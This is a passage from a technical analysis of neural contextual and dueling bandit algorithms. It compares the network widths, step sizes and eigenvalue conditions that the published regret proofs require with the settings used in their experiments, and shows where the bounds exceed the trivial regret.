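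Even where all of this holds, the error bound can be too wide to use. With d̃ = 20, S = 1, λ = 1, δ = 0.05 and κ_μ = 0.105, the confidence radius is 48.5 + 3.1 + 1, or about 53. Suppose people compare the same two responses n times, and the difference between the responses' gradients has length 1 after division by √m. The factor that multiplies the radius is at most 1/√(n + 9.5), so certifying the reward difference to within 0.5 takes about 11,000 comparisons. A standard 95% confidence interval for that one pair, computed from its win rate alone, reaches the same precision with about 150 comparisons when the true difference is 2. Some of the extra comparisons are needed because the bound covers every pair in every round, and much of the rest come from the factor 1/κ_μ.

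## The width and step-size conditions in numbers

The regret theorems for neural bandits hold for any width m ≥ poly(T, L, K, 1/λ, 1/λ₀, log(1/δ)), where the polynomial also depends on 1/κ_μ in the dueling version. The papers give the explicit polynomial in their lemmas and appendices. The power of T matters most. It ranges from 3 to 14 in the published conditions, and is higher when every error term in the proofs is counted. For T = 10,000 rounds, even a power of 3 requires a trillion hidden units per layer.

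### Why each factor of T costs T⁶ in width

The full-network proofs limit how far training moves the weights, and then how far a network that has moved that much can depart from its linear approximation. The penalty on movement gives ‖θ_t − θ₀‖ ≤ τ, with τ = 2√(t/(mλ)). For the departure, Zhou and colleagues use an earlier result on deep ReLU networks:

|f(x;θ) − ⟨g(x;θ₀), θ − θ₀⟩| ≤ C τ^(4/3) L³ √(m log m)

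Substituting τ gives an error of order m^(−1/6) (t/λ)^(2/3), ignoring L and log m. Because the exponent of m is only −1/6, reducing the error tenfold requires a network a million times wider. Each factor of T in an error term therefore multiplies the required width by T⁶.

The power 4/3 comes from the kink in ReLU, where a hidden unit's gradient jumps as the unit switches on or off. A unit's input has typical size 1/√m, so about βm units lie within β/√m of the kink and switch easily. Any other unit has to move by at least β/√m to switch, so a total movement of τ can switch at most τ²m/β² of them. The two counts are equal at β = τ^(2/3), so up to a fraction τ^(2/3) of the units switch. This changes the gradient, which has length of order √m, by a relative amount τ^(1/3). Multiplying that change by the distance τ gives an error of τ^(4/3)√m. Smooth activations have no such jumps. If their error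 fell like 1/√m, as the laziness measure of Chizat and colleagues does for smooth two-layer networks at this scaling, each factor of T in the error would raise the required width by only T².

### Published powers and implied powers

Verma and colleagues list four conditions for the dueling algorithms, with an unspecified constant C and with L_μ as the largest slope of the link function:

- m ≥ C T⁴K⁴L⁶ log(T²K²L/δ) / λ₀⁴
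- m/(log m)³ ≥ C T⁸L²¹ / (κ_μ³λ⁵)
- m/(log m)³ ≥ C T¹⁴L²¹L_μ⁶ / (κ_μ³λ¹¹)
- m/(log m)³ ≥ C T¹⁴L¹⁸ / λ⁸

The condition with λ₀ ensures that the initial gradient features can express the reward. The T⁸ condition justifies replacing trained gradients with initial ones, and the T¹⁴ condition with L_μ justifies replacing the network's outputs with linear ones inside μ. The last condition keeps each round's linearisation error below 1/T, so the T rounds together add at most a constant to the regret. The paper's error term is of order m^(−1/6)T^(4/3), and requiring this to be at most 1/T gives m^(1/6) ≥ T^(7/3), or m ≥ T¹⁴. With the exponent of T corrected to 2/3, both T¹⁴ conditions fall to T¹⁰.

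Larger reward differences also raise the required width through the factor 1/κ_μ³, which is about 860 when the differences reach 2 and about 10¹³ when they reach 10.

For NeuralUCB, Zhou and colleagues require m ≥ C T⁷L²¹(log m)³/λ⁷ in the lemma that places the true linear parameter inside the confidence ellipsoid. The regret proof then assumes m is "sufficiently large" to absorb the remaining errors. The linearisation errors, summed over all rounds, are of order m^(−1/6)T^(8/3), so keeping them constant requires m of order T¹⁶. The confidence radius also includes a term for the difference between training the network and training its linearisation. This term is of order m^(−1/6)T^(19/6), so keeping it constant requires m of order T¹⁹. The paper does not state these two exponents, but they follow by arithmetic from its formulas.

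The appendix supports lower powers of T in the width condition. It gives a single-round linearisation error of m^(−1/6)t^(2/3), which is smaller than the main text's by a factor of T and reduces T¹⁶ to T¹⁰. The T¹⁹ term comes from the sum of two errors that grow like t^(7/6) and t^(5/3). The paper gives this sum as t^(13/6), but it should be of order t^(5/3), which reduces T¹⁹ to T¹⁶. The proof also multiplies a distance by the largest eigenvalue of the data matrix, although the square root of that eigenvalue is enough. Using the square root reduces the term further, to T¹³.

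In one place the appendix is stricter than the main text. Its lemma on gradient descent ties the width to the step size, and at the step size used in the theorem this condition amounts to T¹³. The stated T⁷ is therefore too small for the confidence lemma to follow from the appendix. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Thompson Sampling*, print the corresponding requirement for NeuralTS in full:

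m/(log m)³ ≥ C [ TL¹²/λ + T⁷L¹⁸(λ + LT)⁶/λ⁸ + T⁷L²¹(1 + √(T/λ))⁶/λ⁷ ]

For fixed λ, the middle term is of order T¹³. The NeuralTS proof also adds an error of order m^(−1/6)T^(13/6) to each round's regret, which again requires m to be of order T¹⁹, or T¹⁶ without the same surplus factor of √T.

Two algorithms that explore only with the last layer have milder conditions. Oh and colleagues prove their dueling result for a width of order T⁶. They also report a width of T³ for Neural-LinUCB, which Xu, Wen and colleagues (2020) introduced for numeric rewards in *Neural Contextual Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration*. The two middle columns below cover only the proofs whose error terms appear above.

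| Algorithm | Stated power | Implied by the printed error terms | After the corrections | Stated power at T = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralUCB | T⁷ | T¹⁹ | T¹³ | 10²⁸ |
| NeuralTS | T¹³ | T¹⁹ | T¹⁶ | 10⁵² |
| NDB-UCB and NDB-TS | T¹⁴ | T¹⁴ | T¹⁰ | 10⁵⁶ |
| Last-layer dueling (Oh and colleagues) | T⁶ | – | – | 10²⁴ |
| Neural-LinUCB (Xu and colleagues) | T³ | – | – | 10¹² |

These discrepancies don't invalidate the theorems, which require only some polynomial width, but they do affect comparisons between papers. By the stated powers, preference feedback squares the required width, from NeuralUCB's T⁷ to T¹⁴. If both widths are calculated the same way, NeuralUCB needs the wider network, mainly because Verma and colleagues assume that training reaches a zero gradient, which leaves no optimisation errors to control. Letting the summed errors reach √T instead of a constant could reduce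 the required width by a factor of T³ in all the proofs, and the regret would still grow like √T.

The user has to know the number of rounds, T, in advance to choose the width. If T is unknown, Zhang and colleagues suggest restarting the algorithm each time the number of rounds doubles. If the width must grow as T¹³, each restart requires a network 2¹³ = 8,192 times as wide as the one before.

### NeuralUCB with 20 hidden units

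Zhou and colleagues' synthetic experiments are a concrete example, with T = 10,000 rounds, d = 20 inputs, L = 2 and m = 20. The figures below use λ = 1 and set every unstated constant to 1, so only their orders of magnitude are meaningful.

| Quantity | Value at m = 20 | Value the proof needs |
|---|---|---|
| Width, from T⁷ alone | 20 | 10²⁸ |
| Width, from T⁷L²¹(log m)³ | 20 | 1.7 × 10⁴⁰ |
| Summed linearisation error, main text | 4 × 10¹¹ | about 1 |
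| Summed linearisation error, appendix | 4 × 10⁷ | about 1 |
| Limit on weight movement, τ | 45 | 0.003 |

Regret cannot exceed 10,000 here, so even the smaller of the two error terms is about 4,000 times the trivial bound.

The movement limit of 45 is about seven times the length of the initial weight vector, which is about 6.5. (Half of the first-layer weights start at zero and the rest have variance 4/m, which gives a squared length of 2d = 40, and the output layer adds 2.) The penalty term gives 45 only as an upper limit, so the trained network may move much less.

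Measuring the movement would still not make the proof apply at this width. The linearisation result holds only if τ ≤ C L^(−6)(log m)^(−3/2), which is 0.003 for m = 20. According to the same set of lemmas, the gradient has length at most about √(mL) = 6.3 near initialisation, so raising a prediction from 0 to 1 takes a movement of at least 0.16. With constants of 1, a network of this size cannot fit even a single reward of 1 and stay within the range of the result. That becomes possible only at a width of about 8 million. The proof requires an even larger width because it allows the movement to grow like √T and the errors to add up over the rounds.

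For a fixed width, the conditions also limit the number of rounds T. A width of 100 satisfies m ≥ T⁷ for only one round. A width of a million satisfies it for up to seven rounds, and satisfies m ≥ T³ for up to 100.

A larger penalty λ keeps the network's weights closer to their initial values but weakens the regret bound. Raising λ from 1 to √T = 100 cuts T⁷/λ⁷ from 10²⁸ to 10¹⁴ and the movement limit from 45 to 4.5. The regret bound contains a term proportional to √λ·S·√(d̃T), which becomes ten times larger in this example and grows as T^(3/4) instead of √T if S and d̃ stay fixed. At λ = T, the confidence lemma's stated condition no longer contains a power of T, but the regret bound grows at least as fast as T and so guarantees nothing. Controlling the summed linearisation error still requires a width of T⁶.

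### Step size and number of steps

The NeuralUCB theorem sets the step size to η = C/(mTL + mλ), which is 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ in the example. The denominator is an upper bound on the curvature of the linearised loss, with up to mTL from the data and mλ from the penalty. A step size much larger than the reciprocal of this bound could overshoot in the direction of greatest curvature.

So small a step makes progress slow in the flattest direction, where only the penalty provides curvature. There the remaining error shrinks by a factor of about 1 − λ/(TL) per step, or 1 − 1/20,000. The number of steps in each round therefore has to be

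J = 2 (TL/λ) log( √T(λ + CTL) / (λS) )

Zhou and colleagues print the fraction inside the logarithm upside down, which would make J negative. The width cancels because it scales the curvature of the data and of the penalty equally. With S = 1, J is about 580,000. The corresponding formula for NeuralTS gives about 610,000 with δ = 0.05.

Algorithm 1 in the NeuralUCB paper retrains the network from its initial weights after every round. At 580,000 steps per round, this takes 5.8 billion passes over data sets averaging 5,000 examples, or about 3 × 10¹³ gradient evaluations. The experiments retrain only once every 50 rounds, with J = t steps on batches of 50 examples, which takes about 5 × 10⁷ gradient evaluations.

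The regret bound is very sensitive to taking too few gradient descent steps. With 10,000 steps in the last round instead of 580,000, the proof's allowance for unfinished training adds about 1.6 million to a confidence radius that would otherwise be about 14 (for unit noise, δ = 0.05 and features spread over 20 directions). Much of this is an overestimate, because gradient descent converges most slowly in directions about which the data contain almost no information. In those directions the penalised solution hardly differs from the initial weights, so gradient descent has little distance to cover.

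Theory and practice differ much less on the step size than on the width. Zhou and colleagues try step sizes from 0.001 to 0.1, while the theory sums the loss over all examples and gives a step size of 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ at round 10,000. If an implementation averages the loss over a batch instead, the values they try correspond to between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵ on the summed loss, a range that includes the theoretical value. Without this conversion, they are 400 to 40,000 times larger than the theoretical value.

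In the appendix lemma that leads to T¹³, smaller steps require a wider network. Halving the constant in the step size η multiplies the required width by 64. This is probably an artefact of the proof, since gradient descent with smaller steps follows gradient flow more closely.

### Repeated contexts and the smallest eigenvalue

The condition with λ₀ comes from the step of the proof that constructs a parameter vector θ* whose linear predictions equal the true reward on all TK contexts. This step requires the gradient features of those contexts to be linearly independent. In the infinite-width limit, they are independent because the smallest eigenvalue of H is assumed to be λ₀ > 0. For a finite network, the matrix of the features' inner products must be close enough to H for them to remain independent.

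Zhou and colleagues allow each entry of the matrix an error of ε = λ₀/(2TK). The TK × TK matrix is then within λ₀/2 of H, so its smallest eigenvalue is at least λ₀/2. This accuracy requires a width of order L⁶ log(TKL/δ)/ε⁴, and substituting ε gives the factor T⁴K⁴/λ₀⁴. In the example, with K = 4, δ = 0.05 and a generous λ₀ = 1, the width is about 4 × 10²¹.

If the same context appears twice, H has two identical rows, so λ₀ is zero. No finite width then satisfies the condition, and the reward norm S, which depends on H⁻¹, is undefined. Repeats are common in practice, for example when a returning user sees the same item with unchanged features. Zhou and colleagues describe the assumption that λ₀ is positive as mild because it holds whenever no two contexts are parallel.

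The problem with exact repeats can be fixed by using the matrix of distinct contexts to define λ₀ and S. Copies of a context have the same true reward, so a θ* that is correct on the distinct contexts is correct on all of them. The effective dimension should still count the repeats, because the log-determinant in the regret proof grows with every observation, including repeat observations of the same arm.

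Near-repeated contexts remain a problem after this repair. The smallest eigenvalue of H cannot exceed that of the 2 × 2 submatrix for any pair of contexts. For the two-layer kernel, a pair separated by a small angle φ (in radians) therefore limits λ₀ to about φ/(2π) + 3φ²/4. Two contexts one degree apart limit λ₀ to about 0.003, and the factor 1/λ₀⁴ then multiplies the required width by about 10¹⁰. Close pairs become unavoidable as contexts accumulate in a space of fixed dimension, so λ₀ shrinks as T grows, and the required width grows faster than the formula's explicit T⁴ factor.

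### How last-layer exploration lowers the power

Neural-LinUCB treats the output of the last hidden layer as a d-dimensional feature vector and runs a linear bandit algorithm on it, so ridge regression gives the output weights with an explicit formula. Gradient descent retrains the hidden layers once every H rounds, always from the same initial weights. In the example above, Neural-LinUCB would invert a 20 × 20 matrix, while NeuralUCB would invert a 420 × 420 matrix.

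Oh and colleagues attribute the lower power to the ridge formula, which they say gives a bound on the estimate's length that does not depend on time. This is plausible in a linear model, up to logarithmic factors, because the confidence ellipsoid places θ̂_t within β_t/√λ of the true parameter.

A rough calculation reproduces both exponents. Suppose the relevant weights move by at most R/√m, with R independent of t. The ReLU result then gives a linearisation error of order m^(−1/6)R^(4/3) in each round. Keeping each round's error to at most 1/T requires m ≥ T⁶, while letting the errors add up to √T requires m ≥ T³. This calculation doesn't replace either proof, but it suggests that part of the difference between T³ and T⁶ could come from how much total error each proof allows. Oh and colleagues attribute the difference to the lack of an explicit formula for duels.

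A version of their iterative bound might also help NeuralUCB. If the NeuralUCB ellipsoid holds, then

‖θ_t − θ₀‖ ≤ (S + γ_t/√λ)/√m

where γ_t is the confidence radius. With S = 1, unit noise, δ = 0.05 and features spread evenly over 20 directions, this limits the movement to about 3.3 instead of 45. If all 40,000 feature vectors are orthogonal, the limit is about 38 and the gain nearly disappears. The improvement therefore depends on a small effective dimension, and someone would still have to prove that the ellipsoid holds at the smaller width.

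The lack of a closed-form estimate, the reason Oh and colleagues suggest, does not fully explain the T¹⁴ in Verma and colleagues' condition. NeuralUCB also lacks a closed-form estimate, yet Oh and colleagues list it at T⁷ in their comparison. The extra exponent in the dueling paper's error term accounts for a factor of T⁴.

Both last-layer methods have lower powers, but they assume that the reward is linear in d unknown features, which the network's own features must then approximate. Xu and colleagues' analysis of the hidden layers still uses the neural tangent kernel. A width of T³ therefore keeps the network near its linearisation with fewer neurons, but does not extend the guarantee to networks that learn features.

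### Networks narrower than the conditions allow

All of these are sufficient conditions. If m exceeds the threshold, the regret bound holds with high probability. If m is below it, the theorem gives no guarantee, but the network may still be close to linear and the regret may still be low. Zhou and colleagues note that their width bound is probably not tight, so they choose smaller networks. Zhang and colleagues report good performance at m = 100 and attribute the discrepancy to the limits of current NTK theory.

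The size of the exponents partly supports them. Algebra alone lowered NeuralUCB's width condition from T¹⁹ to T¹³, so the power of T reflects slack in the proof at least as much as the width a network needs. Showing that this width is necessary would take a different kind of result, such as a bandit problem on which every narrower network has high regret.

Low regret at m = 100 is not evidence for the theorem, because a network could achieve it by staying near its linearisation or by learning useful features, and the proof would not explain the result in the second case. The papers also leave the constants C unspecified, so a user cannot confirm that a particular network is wide enough for the theorem to apply.

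## When the regret bound exceeds the trivial bound

An infinitely wide network satisfies every width condition, and its linearisation errors vanish. NeuralUCB's guarantee then depends only on the kernel matrix H, the penalty λ and the vector h of true rewards on all TK contexts. Deb, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Bandits with Online Neural Regression*, write what remains of the bound, without constants, as

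B = √T [ log det(I + H/λ) + S √(λ log det(I + H/λ)) ]

The log-determinant equals d̃ log(1 + TK/λ), so the first term is d̃√T log(1 + TK/λ), including the logarithm that the shorthand d̃√T omits. This term alone is below T only if the log-determinant is below √T, which is 100 for 10,000 rounds.

### Rewards that make the bound vacuous

Deb and colleagues prove that there is always a reward vector for which B is at least √K·T/√2, or about 1.4T with four arms. In their proof, each eigenvector u_i of H, with eigenvalue λ_i, adds log(1 + λ_i/λ) to the log-determinant and (u_iᵀh)²/λ_i to S². The first contribution is large when λ_i is large, and the second when λ_i is small. If the reward has a component of at least 1/√2 along every eigenvector, no set of eigenvalues keeps both terms of the bound small.

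The paper describes this reward vector as making a 45° angle with every eigenvector, which is impossible with more than two eigenvectors because the squared cosines of the angles must sum to 1. The proof only requires each inner product u_iᵀh to equal 1/√2, which a longer vector can satisfy, but the paper doesn't check that the entries of this vector are valid rewards between 0 and 1. We can ensure valid rewards by setting each context's reward to 0 or 1 with an independent fair coin flip. The expected value of hᵀH⁻¹h is then at least a quarter of the trace of H⁻¹. At least one outcome of the coin flips gives a value at least as large as this average, and the proof works for those rewards with 1/2 in place of 1/√2.

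The theorem's lower bound on B is also weaker than it could be, because the proof discards the cross terms in a product of two sums. Applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality to the whole product shows that B is at least K·T^(3/2)/2 for the coin-flip rewards, which is two million when T = 10,000 and K = 4.

The theorems put a lower limit on the regret bound B, not on the regret itself, although a heading in the paper's appendix refers to "Ω(T) regret for NeuralUCB". For example, if all eigenvalues of H equal 1 and every arm has a reward of 1/√2 in every round, the rewards meet the theorem's condition and B is far above T, but the regret is zero because all arms are equally good.

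For coin-flip rewards, by contrast, the regret itself is linear. The eigenvalues of H can all be positive only if all contexts are distinct, so every arm is new and earlier rewards carry no information about it. Any learner then averages 0.5 per round, while the best of four arms averages 0.94. No algorithm can achieve regret below about 0.44T here, so the large bound is not a weakness specific to NeuralUCB. A bound of this kind can be informative only when rewards are concentrated along the eigenvectors of H with large eigenvalues.

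A second theorem by Deb and colleagues states that, for every reward vector h, B is at least √K·T·‖h‖/√c, where c is the condition number of H (its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest). However, the last step of the proof requires ‖h‖ ≤ √c. For longer reward vectors, the lower bound is √K·T. A small condition number means that all eigenvalues have similar sizes, so no direction is negligible.

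A simpler argument applies to NeuralTS. If every eigenvalue is at least λ₀, the log-determinant is at least TK log(1 + λ₀/λ), so for a fixed λ₀ the bound grows like T^(3/2) whatever the reward. The same argument applies to NeuralUCB, whose bound contains the same term. An informative bound requires a log-determinant below √T, so λ₀ has to fall to about λ/(K√T), which is 0.0025 for T = 10,000, K = 4 and λ = 1. The required network is then much wider, because the width condition contains the factor 1/λ₀⁴, which is about 26 billion for this λ₀.

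### Four kernel matrices

With T = 10,000, K = 4 and λ = 1, H has 40,000 eigenvalues. If all of them equal 1, the log-determinant is 40,000 × log 2 = 27,726 and d̃ is 2,616. Then d̃√T is about 262,000, or 26 times the trivial bound.

If the same trace is divided equally among 20 eigenvalues of 2,000 each and the rest are negligible, d̃ is about 14 and d̃√T is about 1,400, which is below T. Restoring the logarithm raises the bound to 15,200, again above T. If the 20 eigenvalues keep growing in proportion to T, the first term of the bound falls below T after about 30,000 rounds.

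Actual tangent kernels can be placed between these extremes. On the unit sphere the NTK depends only on the angle between two inputs. Its eigenfunctions are therefore the spherical harmonics, which are polynomials grouped by degree, as Vakili, Bromberg and colleagues (2021) set out in *Uniform Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Neural Networks*. For Zhou and colleagues' two-layer ReLU kernel and 40,000 contexts spread uniformly over the sphere in 20 dimensions, H has approximately

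- one eigenvalue of 13,400, for the constant function,
- 20 eigenvalues of 1,500, for the linear functions,
- 209 eigenvalues of 60, for the quadratic functions,
- and some 39,800 small eigenvalues, most of them well below 1.

The small eigenvalues account for only 7% of the trace but almost 80% of the log-determinant. The log-determinant is about 4,800 in total, which makes d̃ about 450. The table also includes contexts spread over the sphere in three dimensions.

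| Kernel matrix | log det(I + H) | d̃ | d̃√T | √T · log det(I + H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 40,000 eigenvalues equal to 1 | 27,726 | 2,616 | 262,000 | 2.8 million |
| ReLU kernel, uniform contexts, 20 dimensions | 4,800 | 450 | 45,000 | 480,000 |
| ReLU kernel, uniform contexts, 3 dimensions | 670 | 64 | 6,400 | 67,000 |
| 20 eigenvalues of 2,000, the rest negligible | 152 | 14 | 1,400 | 15,200 |

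All four values in the last column exceed 10,000, even without the term in S.

### How the information gain grows

More rounds would help if the log-determinant grew more slowly than √T. Researchers usually study its growth through the maximum information gain γ(n), which is half the largest value of log det(I + H/λ) over any n contexts. (Some papers omit the factor of one half.) In Bayesian terms, γ(n) is the most that n noisy observations can reveal about a function drawn from a Gaussian process with this kernel. Zhang and colleagues point out that the maximum information gain is at least half the log-determinant in their bound, so an upper bound on it also gives one on d̃.

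Vakili and colleagues derive the growth of γ from the kernel's eigenvalues. For a ReLU network with inputs on the sphere in d dimensions, the i-th largest eigenvalue falls like i^(−d/(d−1)). When n contexts cover the sphere evenly, the i-th eigenvalue of the kernel matrix is about n times as large. It stays above λ until i reaches roughly n^((d−1)/d), and each eigenvalue above λ contributes a logarithm to the log-determinant. The smaller eigenvalues together add about as much again, so up to logarithms

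γ(n) ≈ n^((d−1)/d)

In two dimensions γ grows like √n, and in 20 dimensions it grows almost linearly, like n^0.95. Substituting γ(T) for d̃ turns d̃√T into T^((3d−2)/(2d)), which is of order T when d = 2 and grows faster than T when d is larger. For d = 20 and T = 10,000, it is about 630,000. These growth rates omit constants, which also matter. For 40,000 contexts, n^0.95 is about 23,500, but the value calculated above is 4,800.

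Comparing the two bounds at a single value of T can be misleading. In the three-dimensional row of the table, d̃√T is below T at 10,000 rounds. But the log-determinant grows like T^(2/3), so d̃√T overtakes T after a few million rounds and stays above it.

The eigenvalues decay slowly because ReLU has a kink. Vakili and colleagues therefore also analyse activations of the form max(0, u)^s, which give ReLU when s = 1 and become smoother as s increases. They find that the existing neural bandit bounds grow more slowly than T only if s > d/2. If the input dimension d is 20, s must be at least 11.

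*Sample-Then-Optimize Batch Neural Thompson Sampling* (2022) also uses γ to bound the regret of a neural algorithm that chooses several inputs at a time. Its first theorem assumes an infinitely wide network and a reward function drawn at random with the NTK as its covariance. Even then, the average regret goes to zero only under further conditions.

### Staged algorithms

One factor of √γ in the bound γ√T comes from the confidence radius, which must be valid even when past rewards influenced which arms the learner chose. Without that influence, the prediction error at any one arm would be a sum of noise terms with fixed weights, and a radius of about S + 2ν√(log(1/δ)), which has no log-determinant, would be enough. Covering all 40,000 arms at once only requires dividing δ by 40,000. For the uniform contexts in 20 dimensions, with unit noise, S = 1 and δ = 0.05, the resulting radius is about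 8, while the ellipsoid's is about 70.

Staged algorithms arrange the data so that the smaller radius is valid. They are known as "Sup" variants, after SupLinUCB, the version for linear rewards. The algorithm keeps about log T separate data sets, one for each level of uncertainty, and goes through them in order in every round:

1. At stage r, it computes the uncertainty of each remaining arm from that stage's data alone.
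2. If some arm's uncertainty exceeds 2^(−r), it plays that arm and adds the result to the stage's data set.
3. Otherwise, it removes every arm whose upper confidence bound is below another arm's lower bound, and moves on to stage r + 1.
4. Once every remaining arm's uncertainty is at most about 1/√T, it plays the arm with the highest upper bound.

The uncertainty depends on the contexts in the data set, not on their rewards, so the rewards in a stage's data set don't influence which arms the algorithm adds to that set. *Neural Contextual Bandits without Regret* (Kassraie and Krause, 2021) used this design to prove the first sublinear bounds for general context sequences, with both fully connected and convolutional networks. For ReLU networks, the bound is of order √(γT), which is T^((2d−1)/(2d)).

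This rate is always below T, but only slightly when d is large. With d = 20 and T = 10,000, it gives T^0.975, or about 7,900, before constants and logarithms. The corresponding average regret per round shrinks like T^(−1/40), so halving it takes about a trillion (2⁴⁰) times as many rounds. For particular contexts, the actual log-determinant can replace the worst-case value. In the order of the table, √(T · log det) is 16,700, 6,900, 2,600 and 1,200. The last three are below the trivial bound of 10,000, while none of NeuralUCB's values are.

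Salgia, Vakili and Zhao (2022), in *Provably and Practically Efficient Neural Contextual Bandits*, extend the staged analysis to smoother activations and obtain

R_T ≈ T^((2d+2s−3)/(2d+4s−4))

With d = 20 and T = 10,000, the rate falls from 7,900 for ReLU to 5,300 for s = 2 and 3,800 for s = 3. As s increases further, the exponent approaches 1/2. But fewer reward functions have a finite norm under a smoother kernel, so S may be very large or infinite for a reward with sharp edges. Vakili and colleagues add that the constants in their eigenvalue rates grow exponentially with depth when s > 1.

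Staged algorithms also tend to perform poorly in practice. Salgia and colleagues say this is because such algorithms keep exploring arms that are probably bad. Their algorithm, NeuralGCB, keeps the separate data sets but exploits earlier. It plays the arm with the highest upper confidence bound as soon as that arm's uncertainty is of order 1/√t, even at an early stage. If an arm is still too uncertain, NeuralGCB first plays the best arm according to the previous stage for a fixed number of rounds. That number matches the number of exploratory rounds at each stage, so the order of the regret bound stays the same.

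Proving a similar bound for NeuralUCB itself would require a smaller confidence radius without the separate data sets. Vakili and colleagues describe whether bandit algorithms in the kernel regime can always have sublinear regret bounds as an open problem. The staged proofs resolve this question for algorithms designed to avoid the difficulty, but the original NeuralUCB and NeuralTS still have only the d̃√T bound.

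### The low-dimensional defence

Defenders of the d̃√T bounds reply that real contexts do not fill a sphere. If the contexts lie close to a low-dimensional subspace, most eigenvalues of H are negligible and d̃ stays small, as in the last row of the table. Deb and colleagues themselves note, citing Zhou and colleagues, that d̃ can be logarithmic in T.

The defence works if the gradient features lie near a low-dimensional subspace. Low-dimensional inputs are not enough, since even three-dimensional inputs give a log-determinant that grows like T^(2/3). Polynomial decay of the eigenvalues, which Deb and colleagues give as the condition for logarithmic growth, is also too weak. Eigenvalues that fall like i^(−a) make the log-determinant grow like T^(1/a), and for ReLU networks with d-dimensional inputs, a = d/(d−1), which is barely above 1 when d is large. Logarithmic growth requires the features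 to span a finite number of directions, and exponentially decaying eigenvalues give growth like a power of log T.

A fixed catalogue of M distinct contexts meets the requirement, since their features span at most M directions however often the contexts recur. The requirement is harder to meet when contexts vary slightly around fixed centres. Each context adds at most its squared distance from the subspace, divided by λ, to the log-determinant. With 40,000 contexts, the total added stays below 100 if the average squared distance is at most 0.0025. For the two-layer ReLU kernel, two inputs separated by a small angle φ (in radians) have features at a squared distance of about φ/π + 3φ²/2. By this estimate, contexts grouped around 20 centres would have to lie within about 0.4° of them. The contexts could vary much more under a smooth kernel, whose squared feature distance has no term proportional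 to φ.

The reward vector also has to lie along the same few directions. In the example with 20 large eigenvalues, a reward vector entirely within those directions has S of at most about 4.5. If the other eigenvalues are 0.0025 and 0.1% of the reward vector's squared length (20,000 in total) lies along their eigenvectors, S rises to about 89 and the second term of the bound becomes about 140,000, or 14 times the trivial bound.

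Whether the defence holds for a given application is therefore an empirical question, and much of it can be answered with little computation. The log-determinant of a 40,000 × 40,000 matrix requires only the contexts and takes about 2 × 10¹³ arithmetic operations, which one machine can easily perform. Kassraie and Krause plot the information gain on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. S can be calculated only where the true rewards are also known, as they are when researchers turn a classification data set into a bandit problem by giving a reward of 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise.

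In their experiments, Salgia and colleagues set S to 4 for synthetic rewards and 1 for real data. One of the synthetic rewards is 4(aᵀx)², where x has ten dimensions and a is a random unit vector. Its norm under the two-layer ReLU kernel is about 5.3, so S = 4 is slightly too low even for a smooth quadratic.

### The same test for duels

Comparing pairs of arms adds no feature directions beyond those of single arms, so d̃ in the dueling setting grows with the same power of T, which is (d−1)/d for ReLU networks. The dueling regret bound, of order d̃√T/κ_μ, therefore also grows faster than T when d is above 2 and the contexts fill the sphere. The same is true of the bound for the kernel method MaxMinLCB if it uses the NTK, since that bound is of order γ_T√T.

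With few arms per round, the dueling d̃ can still be smaller than its counterpart for numeric rewards. Suppose the features of all 40,000 arms are mutually orthogonal with length 1. The differences among the four arms in a round span three directions, each with an eigenvalue of 4, which the definition of d̃ multiplies by κ_μ = 0.105. The dueling d̃ is then 30,000 × log(1 + 4 × 0.105), or about 10,500, compared with 27,726 for the corresponding log-determinant in NeuralUCB's bound.

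Dividing by κ_μ more than cancels this advantage. The leading term of the dueling bound is about 10 million, almost four times NeuralUCB's 2.8 million. If the features spread evenly over 20 directions, the dueling d̃ is about 129 and the leading term is about 123,000, which is 12 times the trivial bound. Even in this favourable case, and without the constants and the term in S, an infinitely wide network would need about 6 million comparisons before the leading term fell below T.

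## Experiments at practical network widths

For runs of 10,000 rounds, most of the regret bounds above exceed the largest possible regret. In practice, the algorithms' regret is far below these bounds. With 20 to 100 hidden units per layer, NeuralUCB, NeuralTS and the neural dueling algorithms have lower regret than linear methods on most of the published test problems. These results support the theorems only to the extent that the code follows the procedure in the proofs, and in all of these papers the code differs from that procedure.

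### Theory and procedure

Zhou and colleagues test NeuralUCB on three synthetic rewards, with 20-dimensional inputs, four arms and 10,000 rounds. The rewards are 10(aᵀx)², ‖Ax‖² and cos(3aᵀx), where x is the input, a is a random vector and A is a random matrix. Each observation has Gaussian noise of variance 1. They also turn four classification data sets into bandit problems of 15,000 rounds each. Each class becomes an arm, and the learner loses 1 when it picks the wrong class. An arm's feature vector has one block per class, with the input in that arm's block and zeros elsewhere.

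Zhang and colleagues use the same conversion to test NeuralTS on six data sets, mostly for 10,000 rounds. Verma and colleagues test their dueling algorithms on synthetic rewards with five inputs and five arms. Oh and colleagues test NVLDB, their algorithm that explores with only the last layer, on similar synthetic problems.

The table compares each theorem's requirements with the experiments. NeuralUCB and NeuralTS calculate each arm's uncertainty from the matrices Z and U, which play the role of V in the linear recipe. The exploration multiplier, γ or ν, scales that uncertainty in NeuralUCB's bonus or in the spread of NeuralTS's random samples. The widths and step counts are for T = 10,000, with unstated constants set to 1.

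| Algorithm | Quantity | Theorem | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralUCB | Hidden width | 10²⁸ | 20 (synthetic), 100 (real data) |
| | Training | Gradient descent after every round | Stochastic gradient descent every 50 or 100 rounds |
| | Exploration multiplier γ | Formula that grows with the log-determinant | Constant, best of four values |
| | Matrix Z | Full | Full (synthetic), diagonal (real data) |
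| | Penalty λ | At least 1 | 0.0001 to 0.1 (real data) |
| NeuralTS | Hidden width | 10⁵² | 100 |
| | Gradient steps per update | About 610,000 | 100 |
| | Exploration multiplier ν | Formula | Constant, from 0.00001 to 0.1 |
| | Matrix U | Full | Diagonal |
| NDB-UCB, NDB-TS | Hidden width | 10⁵⁶ | 50 |
| | Training | To a zero gradient in every round | 50 steps every 20 rounds |
| | Gradient features | g(x;θ₀)/√m | g(x;θ_t), recomputed for all past pairs |
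| | Penalty | (mλ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² | λ‖θ‖² |
| | Exploration multiplier ν | Formula | 1 |
| NVLDB | Hidden width | 10²⁴ | 100, with extra runs at 500 and 1,000 |
| | Step size | Below about 10⁻³³ | 0.001, with the Adam optimiser |

The diagonal matrix saves a lot of memory. Each arm in the MNIST problem has 7,840 features, so a network with 100 hidden units has 784,100 weights. The full matrix would need about 2.5 terabytes in single precision.

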